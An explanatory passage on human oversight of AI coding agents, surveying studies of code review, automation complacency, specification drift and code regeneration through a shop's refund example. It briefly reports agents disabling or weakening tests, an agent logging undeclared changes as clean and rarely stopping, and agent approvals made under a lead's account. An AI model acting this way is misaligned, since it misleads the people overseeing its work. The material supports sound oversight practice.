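For a refund, the tool might highlight a line that splits the amount in the proportion the customer paid and prompt the owner to say whether they want that split. An ordinary summary might leave the split out, but the highlighted line comes from the code, so the owner can see the choice even if the agent never reported it.

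The researchers first examined about 400 bugs in programs written by two AI models. In the English text, people could recognise 156 of the 191 bugs from DeepSeek V4 Flash and 169 of the 203 from Claude Opus 4.7. The rest mostly involved details of Python and its libraries. Vague requests caused 44% to 47% of the bugs that people could recognise.

The main test used 1,140 general programming tasks and 30 based on finance papers. The tool raised the share of correct programs from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and the type of task. However, the user was played by an AI system that had the correct solution. A real shop owner has no solution to consult and may be unsure what the answer should be.

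A smaller study had eight participants, half of them professional programmers and half with little programming experience. They worked on eight tasks that the AI had failed at first, using this tool for two tasks each and three other methods for the rest, so there were only 16 attempts with the tool. Its success rate fell between the simulated results for the two models. Participants rated it highest for finding problems and understanding the code, but it slowed them down on short tasks.

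The tool also asks a lot of questions, about 9 per general task and 86 per finance task with GPT-5.4. Between half and two thirds of these questions led to a change in the code. Yuan and colleagues did not separately test whether the descriptions were faithful, and relied on the fixed translation rules instead. The tool often failed when the tests required something the request had not mentioned.

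### Whether to read everything

The argument for reading all the code is that it is the best evidence of what the software does. A specification describes what somebody wanted, and a summary contains what the agent reported. Tests cover the cases somebody chose, but the code determines what happens in all the other cases too. If the agent has added a second way to issue refunds, the specification, summary and tests may not mention it, but it must be in the code.

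On the programming site threedots.tech, a developer describes a simple-looking feature that grew to 50,000 lines and seemed to work. The developer would have released it unread in a side project, but thought the risk of an outage too great to do so in a product people depend on. Reading code also spreads knowledge of it. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, recalls that teams used to learn how their system fitted together by reading each other's changes. A team that hasn't read its refund code won't know where to look when it fails.

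The same 50,000 lines are also the best argument against reading everything. At 400 lines an hour (an invented figure), a programmer would need 125 hours, or about three working weeks, to read them. Osmani explains that review used to keep up because senior engineers could read code faster than junior ones could write it, which is no longer true when an agent writes a thousand lines in moments. O'Reilly Radar's *Beyond Code Review* argues that reviewing soon uses up all the time that AI saved, and that people can rarely tell from code how well a system will perform or cope with growth. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that only about 15% of the changes prompted by code review affected what the program did, while most concerned things like structure and documentation.

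O'Reilly Radar also compares coding agents to compilers, whose output hardly anyone has inspected for decades. When Jonathan Corbet quoted the article on social media, Lars Marowsky-Brée replied that this would be fine once AI translated specifications reliably and deterministically. His objection is strong because a compiler follows the fixed rules of a language that defines what each program means, whereas an agent makes decisions the specification leaves open and may make them differently next time. The comparison works better for code that a verifier has proved against a complete specification, but most of the refund feature will never have such a specification.

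Another AI system can review code that people don't read. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed and fixed. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for a model released five months earlier. The Opus 5 reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before accepting the change and 64.2% of those that people discovered only after accepting it.

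The AI reviewers did worse on large changes, on bugs that depended on distant parts of the code, and on a company's private projects, where performance fell by up to 25.5%. Some relied on misleading descriptions of a change. The scores measure only how many known bugs the reviewers found, not false alarms. The owner should have an AI reviewer read every change, since it costs little, but a person still needs to review the code that moves money. Under Osmani's rule, a person must think through possible attacks on any code that touches logins, payments, secrets or untrusted input, and security software must check it too.

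### Automation complacency

People may pay little attention even to code they have agreed to read. Automation complacency is the tendency to check an automated system less carefully because it is usually right. Psychologists were studying it in aviation by 1993, according to the references in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a paper on overseeing agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related tendency, automation bias, as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. The report cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

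*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes following bad advice from missing a problem that the tool didn't flag. At the shop, a programmer might accept a faulty voucher calculation because the agent explained it well, or overlook the missing lock because the AI reviewer hadn't mentioned it. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which expert developers given AI reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

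*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence from code review. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a project). Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. The changes had not become smaller, and approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up study of the same reviews, found that the effect of experience remained after accounting for the date and the size of the change.

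These results are consistent with reviewer complacency, but Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. All the agents received updates during the study, so some reviewers may have approved more because the code was better. Reviewers also took longer to respond, which the researchers attribute to growing queues.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026 this share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. But in 40.1% of cases, the only person who examined an agent's change was the developer who had asked for it, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. Agents' changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer,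 and less if not.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a typical gap of 8 percentage points between review rates for AI-written and other changes in open-source AI projects. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. However, the review rate was below 30% for accounts that submit changes in bulk.

A review rate also doesn't measure how carefully anyone read. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites studies that found no comments on 64.7% of pull requests and a "looks good to me" on 18%. Khojah and colleagues measured attention by tracking the eyes of 32 software practitioners. People had written all the code in the experiment, but participants looked at it for up to 60% longer when a label attributed it to AI. They didn't scan it any more thoroughly. Each session lasted an hour, so the experiment can't show how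 people read after months of mostly good code.

Together, the studies suggest that people do not trust AI code blindly at first, but that some become less careful with practice. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and taking a second look after a long run of approvals from one person. A shop with one programmer can't rotate reviewers, but it can use another technique that *Trusting the Tool* describes, in which people decide before they see the AI's answer. The programmer could work out the refunds for two awkward orders by hand before opening the agent's tests.

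### A reading plan for the shop

Review tools do little to direct attention. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out that they present every part of an AI's change with the same confidence, so reviewers can't match their effort to the risk. The owner and programmer can set priorities themselves before the agent delivers anything:

| Files | How much to read | What would prompt a deeper look |
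|---|---|---|
| Voucher rules | All, unless a verifier has proved them; then all of the specification | A result that differs from the owner's examples |
| The core that approves refunds | All, including how it locks and saves orders | Any other route to the database or the payment company |
| Conversion of old refund records | All, before it runs | Different totals before and after a trial on a copy |
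| Settings for tests and the verifier | Every changed line | A check that the agent switched off or skipped |
| Tests | Expected results for vouchers; a sample of the rest | A test that the agent deleted or weakened |
| Refund page, 20 files | The file that sends requests to the core, and five others | Code that calculates an amount or sends customer data elsewhere |
| Refund emails | None of the code; three finished emails | A wrong amount or a wrong recipient |
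| Colours and layout | None | Anything in these files besides colours and layout |

The programmer reads the code, while the owner checks the expected refunds and the emails and tries the page. Before either starts, the programmer should look at the list of files the agent changed. If the job was to change the page's colours and the list includes the voucher rules, someone has to read that change in full, whatever the original plan was.

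Sampling is much better at finding repeated errors than single mistakes. If 3 of the 20 page files contain the same careless error, a random sample of five files will include at least one of the three about 60% of the time. If only one file is faulty, the chance is 25%. The plan always includes the file that sends requests to the core, because it is too important to leave to chance.

When the programmer finds a problem, how much more to read depends on what it implies about the rest of the work. A badly named variable in one page file doesn't call for more reading. If a page file calculates a refund amount, the agent has misunderstood what belongs in the core, and the programmer should read the other page files for the same mistake. A disabled test is more serious because it casts doubt on results the team has already accepted. The programmer should turn it back on, run all the tests again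 and read the code it was supposed to cover.

After several jobs in which the sampled page files had no serious problems, the owner might reduce the sample from five files to two. Writing that reduction into the plan is better than letting the review shrink unnoticed because a programmer still opens five files but no longer reads them.

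## Keeping specification and code in agreement

The refund feature may match its specification when it goes live but not a year later. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people who write specifications for coding agents. Most had seen the specification and the code diverge, in two ways that call for opposite fixes.

Suppose the shop's specification gives customers 30 days to return an item. If the agent builds a 60-day window, that is implementation drift, because the agent departed from the specification while writing the code. If the owner later makes 60 days the rule and the specification still says 30, that is spec decay. Drift can turn into decay without any change to the code if the owner notices the agent's mistake and decides to keep it, but nobody updates the specification.

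A specification often starts to go out of date when something else changes. One interviewee said that a small change might be related to ten other features. At the shop, the specifications for order emails and gift receipts may also include the return window, but someone working on refunds may never open those specifications.

### What a check can find

In both cases, a check finds 30 in the specification and 60 in the code. It can't determine which is right, because that depends on what the owner wants now. A tool that always corrected the code would take away days that the owner had promised to customers, while one that always corrected the specification would make the agent's mistake the official rule. Both numbers could also be wrong if the owner has since settled on 45.

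Tests can miss disagreements between the specification and the code. Requesting a refund on day 10 and day 90 gives the same results whether the refund window is 30 or 60 days, so the team also needs a test between day 31 and day 60. Having an agent compare the documents with the code is not reliable either. One interviewee's command for this worked about half the time.

Mistakes also accumulate over successive changes. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 26 programming tasks whose requirements arrived over several rounds. Most agents scored 22 to 40 points higher when they started a round from a correct version of the earlier work than when they built on their own version. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which stopped an agent's run once it failed a round. Weaker agents failed early, while stronger ones got further before they lost track of the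 specification or broke features that had worked.

### Five remedies

The table shows what each remedy would involve when the owner extends the window from 30 to 60 days.

| Remedy | What the team does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One living specification | Changes the number in the specification and the code together | Someone may change only the code |
| A record of each change | Adds an entry with the new rule and keeps the old entries | An agent may follow an old entry |
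| Discarding the specification after use | Asks the agent for the change directly | Nobody can later tell whether 60 was intended |
| Linking clauses to tests | Changes the clause and its test, then the code until it passes | Some clauses are hard to test |
| Regenerating the code | Changes the specification and has the agent write the code again | Other behaviour may change too |

A living specification depends on people updating it, but most specification files in public projects show no revisions after the first version. *The Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) proposes enforcing updates by requiring the agent to change the specification in the same commit (a saved set of changes) as the code. A program blocks the commit if the two disagree. A person must approve any change to the behavior that other parts of the system rely on, so the owner would see a line changing 30 to 60.

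However, the blocking rules mostly concern structure. They stop code that belongs to no specification and any connection between two parts that is not declared in a specification. If a promised behaviour has no test, the program only issues a warning. An agent could build a 60-day window, leave the specification at 30 days and still pass, although Grabowski calls silent drift "a structural impossibility" under this design.

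A record of changes can help settle whether the specification or the code is right. If an entry from June reads "owner extends returns to 60 days for the summer sale", the owner knows why the code allows 60 days, and may realise that the sale is over. Agarwal and colleagues found that most archived records lack such reasons, because agents draft them and describe only what changed. As the archive grows, it also exposes agents to more outdated rules. The researchers suggest giving agents the living specification and keeping the history for people to consult.

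Discarding the specification prevents it from going out of date. Some practitioners do this and keep their acceptance tests or notes in an issue tracker. A team can also discard only the parts that go out of date fastest, such as function names and library versions, which change whenever programmers reorganise the code, even if customers notice no difference. Agarwal and colleagues recommend keeping the intended behaviour in the living specification and treating such details as notes for a single change.

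The team could link clauses to tests by numbering the clause on the return window and attaching a test that checks that the program accepts a refund on day 30 and refuses one on day 31. *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (2026) had AI models cite the relevant requirement beside the code they wrote. An automatic check then detected 86% to 88% of invented content, compared with 0% for the alternatives. The wording of the code varied more between runs because the models had to decide where to put each citation, but that doesn't necessarily affect what the program does.

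*What if the spec doesn't match the code?* describes how the database company MongoDB generated tests from a formal specification. MongoDB wrote the specification for an algorithm, used a tool to explore the states the algorithm could reach, and turned those states into tests for the algorithm's C++ and Go versions. It can regenerate and rerun the tests after any change to the specification, so code that still follows the old rule fails.

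Changing a requirement can break behaviour that previously worked, even when the specification is detailed. Onagh and Nayebi (2026) ran an experiment with 72 people in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*. They found that after a requirement changed, explicit specifications led to breakage in more of the submitted programs, but each affected program lost less of its earlier correct behaviour.

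### Regeneration and the bootstrapping experiment

*Spec-Driven Development* argues that regenerating the code eliminates drift, because nobody edits the code by hand. Regeneration does prevent the gradual divergence that hand edits cause, but the agent can still misread the specification each time it writes the code.

Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, reports an experiment from March 2026 that supports regeneration for a small program. It had three steps:

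1. An AI model wrote a 926-word specification for a coding agent. It covered the commands the agent accepts, how it handles conversations and errors, and the cycle in which it calls tools and reads the results.
2. Claude Code received the specification with the instruction to implement it in a single Python file. The resulting agent worked without manual edits.
3. The new agent received the same specification and the same instruction, and wrote a second agent.

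If F(s, a) is the program that agent a writes from specification s, then

agent₀ = F(s, Claude Code)

agent₁ = F(s, agent₀)

Monperrus checked both programs by hand and found that they satisfied the specification. Compiler writers have a similar milestone, which a compiler reaches when it can compile its own source code. Monperrus concludes that the specification is what a team should keep and review, and that the team can in principle regenerate the code at any time.

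The experiment shows that a page or two of prose can be enough to rebuild a small, useful program. It doesn't show that the two agents behave alike wherever the specification leaves a choice open. The Python program also relies on an AI model to write code, so that model contributed much to the success of the third step. And the agent had no customers used to its old behaviour and no years of stored orders that a new version would have to read.

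Monperrus leaves open whether the method works for specifications of 10,000 or 100,000 words, and notes that only recent models succeed. He cites Attractor, a StrongDM project with a specification of about 34,900 words, as evidence that longer ones are feasible. But he warns that a long specification may contradict itself in ways that appear only in complex situations. The failed attempt to rebuild Symphony, described in Haskell for all, shows that a long, detailed specification does not guarantee a working program.

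*Dude, Where's My Code?* (2026) describes a larger success. An agent wrote about 50,000 lines of standard Unix commands, such as one that sorts text, and the author had it regenerate the code 46 times in six weeks. The runs produced 320,000 lines in total, an average of about 7,000 each, so most of them must have rebuilt only part of the project. The author compared the results with GNU coreutils, an established version of the same commands, and acknowledges that most projects have no such reference. The shop doesn't have one either, because no other program implements its voucher rules.

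### Changes nobody asked for

The main difficulty with regenerating code from prose is that each run may settle the open decisions differently. Suppose the specification gives customers 30 days but doesn't say whether to count from the order or the delivery. The current code counts from delivery, but when the owner raises the assistants' refund limit and regenerates the feature, the new code counts from the order. Customers whose parcels take a week to arrive now have a week less, although nobody asked for that change and both versions satisfy the specification.

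Even rare changes add up. If a specification leaves open 20 decisions that customers would notice, and each has an independent 5% chance of changing in a run, the chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. (The numbers are invented.)

Böckeler got different code each time she generated it from the same Tessl specification, so she kept making the specification more specific to get repeatable results. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, she compares this with model-driven development, an earlier method in which programmers drew or wrote formal models and a generator turned them into code. It never caught on for business software because it was too rigid. She worries that generating code from prose could combine that rigidity with unpredictable results.

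It is less clear how often behaviour changes. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) cites a test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which two programs from the same model gave different results on 28% of inputs and programs from different models on 57%. But *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) found that a model often interprets an ambiguous request the same way every time, sometimes wrongly. On one set of programming problems, models consistently chose the same wrong interpretation for 32% of the tasks. The three models tested are now old.

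These findings are compatible, and together they suggest that regenerating code is riskiest after switching to another model. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026) points out that programs may agree because their makers share a default, not because the specification settled the question. A shop might regenerate ten times with one model and see no change because the model always counts from delivery, but a new model may have a different default.

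Brooker (2026) writes that the unpredictability of turning specifications into code "isn't actually a big deal". That is reasonable for choices nobody will notice. But customers come to rely on the others, so a new version shouldn't switch options just because the owner would have accepted either one at the start. *Disposable Implementations* (2026) argues that a team needs evidence that the system keeps its obligations from one version to the next, as well as tests of each new version. It also warns against using the same tests to guide the agent and to approve its work.

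Tighter specifications help. *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (2026) reports that ten programs generated independently from one strict specification of access rules behaved consistently in its tests. In *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026), AI models rebuilt existing code libraries, which then had to pass tests the models had never seen. The library for YAML, which has a detailed standard, passed all 67. The one for Markdown, a looser format for text, passed 80 of 110 and differed mainly where the specification was ambiguous or silent. (An unambiguity constraint would fix every output, at the price of a complete formal specification.)

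Mitsui proposes preserving individual decisions with "decision pins", which are distinguishing inputs saved with the result a person chose. For each open question, an AI model writes two throwaway programs that are meant to differ only on that point, so the method doesn't depend on ordinary candidate programs disagreeing. The team gives the saved example to the agent whenever it regenerates the code, then tests the new code against it. In all 210 trials, the new code gave the chosen result for the saved input. For other inputs, pins were no better than a written rule that clearly stated when it applied.

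Ordinary generated tests would often miss such a change. Of 600 test suites that AI models wrote for Mitsui's ambiguous tasks, 42.7% had no test that could distinguish the task's two readings.

### The case for frequent rewriting

People who favour frequent rewriting argue that it now takes less effort than understanding old code. *Dude, Where's My Code?* describes a 1,671-line sorting program that an agent generated in 32 minutes. A week later, the structure of the requirements changed. Adapting the old program would have meant reading code the developer had never needed to understand, so the agent wrote a new one. Each rewrite also removes shortcuts that would otherwise accumulate in the code, although gaps in the specification remain.

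*Specification based programming* (Jones, 2026) proposes a routine in which the developer and an AI work on the code for a while, then use the transcript of their conversation to update the specification. The AI regenerates all the software from the updated specification, and the developer tests the result and compares several versions generated from the same text. A reader replied that teams should still keep the source code, because regeneration may not produce an equivalent program.

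A more serious objection is that old code contains lessons nobody wrote down. *The Implementation Remembers* (Chad Fowler, 2026) describes a timeout of exactly 17 seconds, chosen for a reason known only to someone who has since left. At the shop, the refund code might check with the payment company before retrying a failed refund, because the company once reported a failure for a refund that had gone through. An agent working from the specification might leave that check out and refund customers twice.

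Fowler nevertheless favours regeneration, provided the team first moves such lessons out of the code. The team decides what to move by asking whether each piece of information would still be needed if they threw the code away. *When Does a Specification Become a Program?* (Fowler, 2026) describes an odd database instruction that someone added after a query became slow. The team can discard the instruction but needs to keep the requirement that the query finish within 100 milliseconds in 95% of cases. Fowler has not yet seen a substantial system in real use that can reliably regenerate arbitrary parts of itself.

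Lessons can also come from outside the project, since programs often rely on shared libraries whose maintainers keep fixing faults and clarifying rare cases. *Software Supply Chains are Dead* (2026) notes that a team that replaces a library with generated code captures what the maintainers have learned so far but no longer receives what they learn later through updates. *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* supports regenerating code regularly but argues that this will be practical for large programs only if people stop writing specifications in natural language.

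### Contradictions in a long conversation

Jones's cycle relies on turning a conversation into a specification, which is hard to do without losing anything. In *AfterVibe*, an AI model wrote specifications from past conversations and the code changes they had produced. A new agent then tried to recreate each change from the specification alone. It passed all three checks on 54.4% of the tasks the researchers could score.

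Requests in the conversation may also contradict each other. Mitchell and Shaaban (2025) argue in *Position* that requirements accumulate as people keep asking for changes, and that some of them conflict. AI models prioritize the user's latest command over the code's consistency, so they carry it out without pointing out the conflict, and the user never resolves it. Suppose the owner asks for a 30-day refund window in March, asks for 60 days for regular customers in June, and in September tells the agent to refuse every refund after 30 days. The agent may then remove the regular customers' extra time, which the owner had forgotten about.

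Mitchell and Shaaban describe four kinds of fault that can result:

- A new feature contradicts an existing one.
- A change reaches only some parts of the program, so the refund page uses 60 days while the emails still promise 30.
- One part gains a new status, such as "awaiting manager", that other parts cannot handle.
- Several copies of the same calculation develop separately.

One proposal is a second system that turns the user's requests into checkable rules as the work proceeds and asks the user to choose between rules that conflict. A small prototype could find a part of a program that ignored a new order status, but it did not look for contradictory business rules.

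Agents don't always follow the latest instruction. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) found that they had more trouble with an instruction that replaced an earlier one than with a new one, probably because the old instruction interfered. Over a long session, they followed instructions in a project's policy file more reliably than instructions in the conversation. The owner should therefore change the number in a file that the agent reads every time, and delete the old rule instead of adding a correction below it.

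Asking an agent to look for conflicts is worthwhile but may not be enough. In one case that Mitsui studied, a rule overturned an earlier decision even though their texts didn't overlap. Two AI models compared the rules five times each and found no conflict, but running the saved example exposed the conflict immediately. If a saved refund example fails after the September change, the owner still has to decide whether the example is out of date or the new code is wrong.

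## What closer oversight costs and what it gains

Specifications, checkpoints and reviews take time, and much of the evidence that they are worthwhile comes from the companies that make the tools. To gather evidence from other sources, Agarwal and colleagues, the Carnegie Mellon and Google researchers who distinguished implementation drift from spec decay, interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had released a tool of their own, and analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments. They also examined 266 public repositories, selected from about 85,000 that contained specification files.

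Each of the 266 repositories had an open-source licence, at least ten stars (a sign of interest from other users) and at least ten commits that changed a specification. These conditions excluded most homework and abandoned experiments. However, OpenSpec accounts for 78% of the files in the sample, so the results describe its users better than they describe users of other tools.

### What people do with specifications

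OpenSpec and Spec Kit both come with guidance to keep implementation detail out of the specification. Based on an AI model's judgments of a sample of 1,000 documents, an estimated 77.6% of specifications in the repositories contained some anyway, and in 58.2% it filled at least a section. Three quarters of the specifications with such detail named things like classes, file paths or library versions, which go out of date fastest. Interviewees added detail when they doubted that the agent could do the job, or when it needed knowledge the code didn't contain, such as how an internal system reports errors. Better models may make detail added out of doubt unnecessary, but they will still need the information that isn't in the code.

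Most practitioners used specifications selectively. They skipped them for small tasks, bugs and one-off scripts, and one said there was no time for them when a live product needed an urgent repair. An estimated 82% of the specifications in the repositories described new features. Eight interviewees decided when to write a specification mainly by the size or complexity of the task, and seven by risk or uncertainty. The expected-loss rule favours deciding by risk or uncertainty, since even a small change, such as changing who may approve a refund, can lead to large losses.

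People also read less of the specifications than the tools are designed for. Seven interviewees read them in full, seven read parts or skimmed, and five left the review mainly to other agents. In the repositories, 98.3% of specification files had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on specific lines. Other team members may still have read the files and discussed them in a meeting or a chat.

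Nearly all the interviewees checked the code mainly with agent-written tests, and only some also read the code. Agarwal and colleagues warn that when the same agent writes both the specification and the tests, the tests may repeat a misunderstanding in the specification, so a person who only skims the specification may miss the one chance to catch the mistake.

81.5% of the specification files had only one recorded commit. This overstates how many were neglected, because OpenSpec moves the documents for each finished change into an archive that nobody is expected to revise. In that archive, 95.4% of files had a single commit, compared with 47.4% of the files describing the system's current behavior. Some of that 47.4% may describe features that never changed, and the count misses edits made before a file moved to a new folder.

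### Reported benefits and costs

Eighteen of the 21 interviewees said specifications made the agents' work more reliable. They reported less debugging and rework, and said the agents could handle longer tasks with less supervision. But the models were also getting better when the interviewees adopted specifications, so they couldn't tell how much each had contributed. One interviewee thought direct prompting worked much better than detailed plans.

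Fourteen participants mentioned the cost of tokens, and ten mentioned the extra time. Many said they spent more on planning but less on rework. One said planning used 80% of the tokens. Five said that specifications made reviewing easier, but four of them had built their own tools, and several ordinary users found long agent-written documents tiring to read.

A team on Reddit compared spec-driven development with direct prompting and found that the spec-driven runs typically used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team reported, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." The post is anonymous, and its finding doesn't rule out an improvement.

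Whether such a cost matters depends on what it prevents. If a direct run takes an hour and uses $4 of tokens, the spec-driven version would add an hour of waiting and $4 to $8. The voucher mistake in the earlier calculation took 40 hours to repair, so the shop could afford many such runs if they reliably prevented it. For the layout of the refund page, the same expense would be hard to justify. (A complete formal specification can cost far more, as Djinnlang's estimated $1,950 for its translator shows.)

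### Where the person checks

The interviewees used three types of workflow, which differed in where a person checked the agent's work. The last two columns of the table come from matching the study's list of interviewees for each workflow with its lists of who reported what.

| Workflow | Where the person checks | People | Reported more reliable work | Reported extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval at each phase | After every document for every change, and sometimes the code | 7 | 6 | 4 |
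| Approval of the specification, then autonomy | After the specification; tests and reviewing agents check the rest | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Design of the whole system first | Before any code exists, sometimes over months | 3 | 2 | 3 |

People who approved every phase were no more likely to report reliable work than those who approved only the specification, and they complained about time more often. The groups are much too small to conclude that the extra approvals were useless. People may also approve more phases because their work is riskier, and some of those who approved every phase only skimmed documents before approving them.

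The benefits also went to people other than those who did the work. In the few organisations where specifications passed between developers and other roles, people reported a better shared understanding. A product owner told one interviewee that they could now see what the developers were doing. In teams made up only of developers, the specification was often just one more document to read. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this is why people who introduced specifications on their own often met resistance, since their coworkers saw the extra work immediately and the benefit much later, if at all.

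### Specification quality and bug fixes

If specifications help, projects with better ones should have better code. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 109 public repositories. It scores each project's specifications, plans and task lists from 0 to 3 on ten qualities, such as whether requirements are unambiguous and whether they can be checked, then compares projects that scored 23 or more out of 30 with those that scored 18 or less.

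| Median | Low scores | Middle scores | High scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of commits that fix bugs | 20.4% | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| Bugs per 1,000 lines | 0.248 | 0.278 | 0.235 |
| Security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | 0.178 | 0.274 | 0.092 |
| Complexity per 1,000 lines | 162.3 | 161.7 | 137.2 |
| Contributors | 3 | 5.5 | 12.5 |

An automatic analyser counted bugs and vulnerabilities, and measured complexity by the number of branches in the code. The high and low groups did not differ significantly in bugs, statistically, although there was a weak correlation across all projects. The result for complexity was the most consistent. The middle group did no better than the low group on bug fixes and had more vulnerabilities, so results did not improve steadily with each extra point.

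The last row suggests another explanation. A project with a dozen contributors probably has more people reviewing its code and more reason to write things down, so it might have simpler code and better specifications without one causing the other. The researchers also identified bug fixes from commit messages beginning with words like "fix", and teams label commits differently. Claudino and colleagues treat the associations as ideas for further research.

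Each of the 40 recommended practices had the support of a majority of the 15 practitioners asked. One dissenter thought that agents could now work out some of the details, and that splitting up every requirement would leave too much to track. Another questioned planning deliveries in detail early in a project, when people mainly want something that runs.

In a 2026 working paper, Hill used a much larger dataset, 88,052 pull requests from 119 open-source repositories, to study whether spec-driven development reduces defects. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Hill identified spec-driven work by signs in the pull request, such as a linked issue, a reference to a design document or structured requirements in the description. This method could count a link to a one-line bug report and miss a careful specification that the pull request never mentions. Teams may also document difficult changes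 more thoroughly, and difficult changes tend to have more defects anyway. For both reasons, comparing defect rates in these pull requests can't isolate the effect of a specification. It also can't show whether anyone read the specification.

### Reviewing code against a specification

InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (2026) reports a small controlled trial of code review. Five experienced reviewers each examined two AI-written banking services, without being able to run the code. For one service, they had an approved specification and design with 20 numbered rules, including one that a transfer must never create or destroy money. For the other, they had only the code and a list of the operations it offered. One service broke the rules in eleven places and the other in ten.

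| Average per review | With the specification | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| Departures found | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Share of findings tied to a named rule | 81% | 0% |
| Time | 48 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

The specification almost doubled the review time without helping people find more departures. People took about 8.6 minutes to find each departure with the specification and 4.9 minutes without it. AI reviewers showed the same pattern in 90 further reviews. They found about 38% of the departures with or without the specification, and tied 67% of their findings to a rule when they had it.

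The zero for code-only reviews was inevitable, because those reviewers had no rules to cite. The difference still matters in practice, because code-only reviewers kept writing that they couldn't tell whether a behaviour was intended. At the shop, a programmer who notices that the code returns vouchers first would have to ask the owner whether that is a mistake, unless the specification already covers it.

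With five reviewers, the trial could easily have missed a modest improvement in the number of departures found. It also tested only the review stage. A specification may prevent mistakes before the agent writes the code, and checking that requires comparing the code agents write with and without one.

### One application at four levels of detail

In summer 2025, two developers at the University of British Columbia built the same phone application several times with different amounts of guidance. The application lets a group of friends vote on which film to watch. The developers mostly used the coding tool Cursor with Claude Sonnet 4, ran each version three times and kept the best attempt. Wang, Beigi Rizi and colleagues describe the results in *From Specifications to Implementation in the Gen-AI Era*.

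| What the developers supplied | What the AI wrote at a time | Hours of their work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | The whole project | 1 | Features missing, and the program did not run |
| A list of features and a structure for the code | The server, then the phone application | 5 | More features, but it still did not run |
| Detailed use cases and rules for quality, security and testing | One feature | 80 | Closer to the intention, with bugs and unused code |
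| The same, plus a detailed design | One component | 40 | A working application with some remaining faults |

The last two versions shared 25 hours of preparation, mostly spent on the specification. The developers then spent about 55 hours checking and repairing the code written feature by feature, but only 15 on the code written component by component. Smaller pieces made mistakes easier to find and fix. In this project, a detailed specification was much more useful when the developers also divided the work and checked each piece.

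The AI didn't always follow detailed specifications. In a variant of the second version, the developers specified that only a group's owner could start and stop a vote, but the code the AI wrote let any member do it.

The comparison has several problems. The same two people worked on every version, so they knew the application better by the time they tried the closest supervision. They stopped counting the hours for the last version before fixing all its tests. Today's agents are far more capable than the ones tested, so the failures in the first two rows are weak evidence of how they would perform. The advantage of small pieces may also shrink as agents make fewer mistakes, but Wang and colleagues did not test a newer model.

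### Approval at every stage

The closest kind of supervision keeps a person involved throughout. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, published an audit of such a process in November 2026. They had used it with Claude Code for nine pieces of work in seven projects:

1. The agent drafts a decision record, a specification, a plan and a task list. The user approves each one before the next stage begins.
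2. A reviewing agent checks each document against a fixed list of faults for that stage.
3. A separate agent carries out each task and may change only the files named in it.
4. After each block of tasks, the main agent compares the project's files with an inventory from the start of the round. If it finds a change that no task declared, it must stop.

In the four projects with surviving reports, the first review found a fault serious enough to block approval in 15 of 20 documents. The agents that carried out the tasks left only one undeclared change in the project folder, and the check caught it.

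The main agent was less dependable. It recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks (4.5%) and stopped work in only four of those. Most of these changes came from the authors' own requests during a round or from other software on the computer. Eleven is a minimum, because the agent recorded some other undeclared changes as clean or added them to a new inventory. The same agent ran the check, judged the result and decided whether to stop, so the rule depended entirely on its compliance.

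Abdo and Brom had no comparison group, so their audit can't show whether the approvals improved the results or were worth the time. They carried out all the work themselves, and five of the nine jobs produced books, a research dossier or a research paper. Only four jobs reached the final stage, and the agents completed 288 of 581 planned tasks block by block.

Approval records can also make a company's oversight look closer than it is. Abdo and Brom cite a twelve-week study of a financial start-up that required someone other than a change's author to review it. In 71 of 263 cases, the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account.

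Even carefully written documents don't guarantee usable software. *Everything but the Software* (Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin, 2026) describes how Servera Bondroit spent weeks on the requirements for an application that helps housing staff coordinate energy-saving work. Agents then completed 47 of more than 180 planned jobs in five days, and the automatic checks passed. Within a few minutes of trying the new application, Servera Bondroit found that it was impossible to sign in, although signing in had worked in an earlier prototype.

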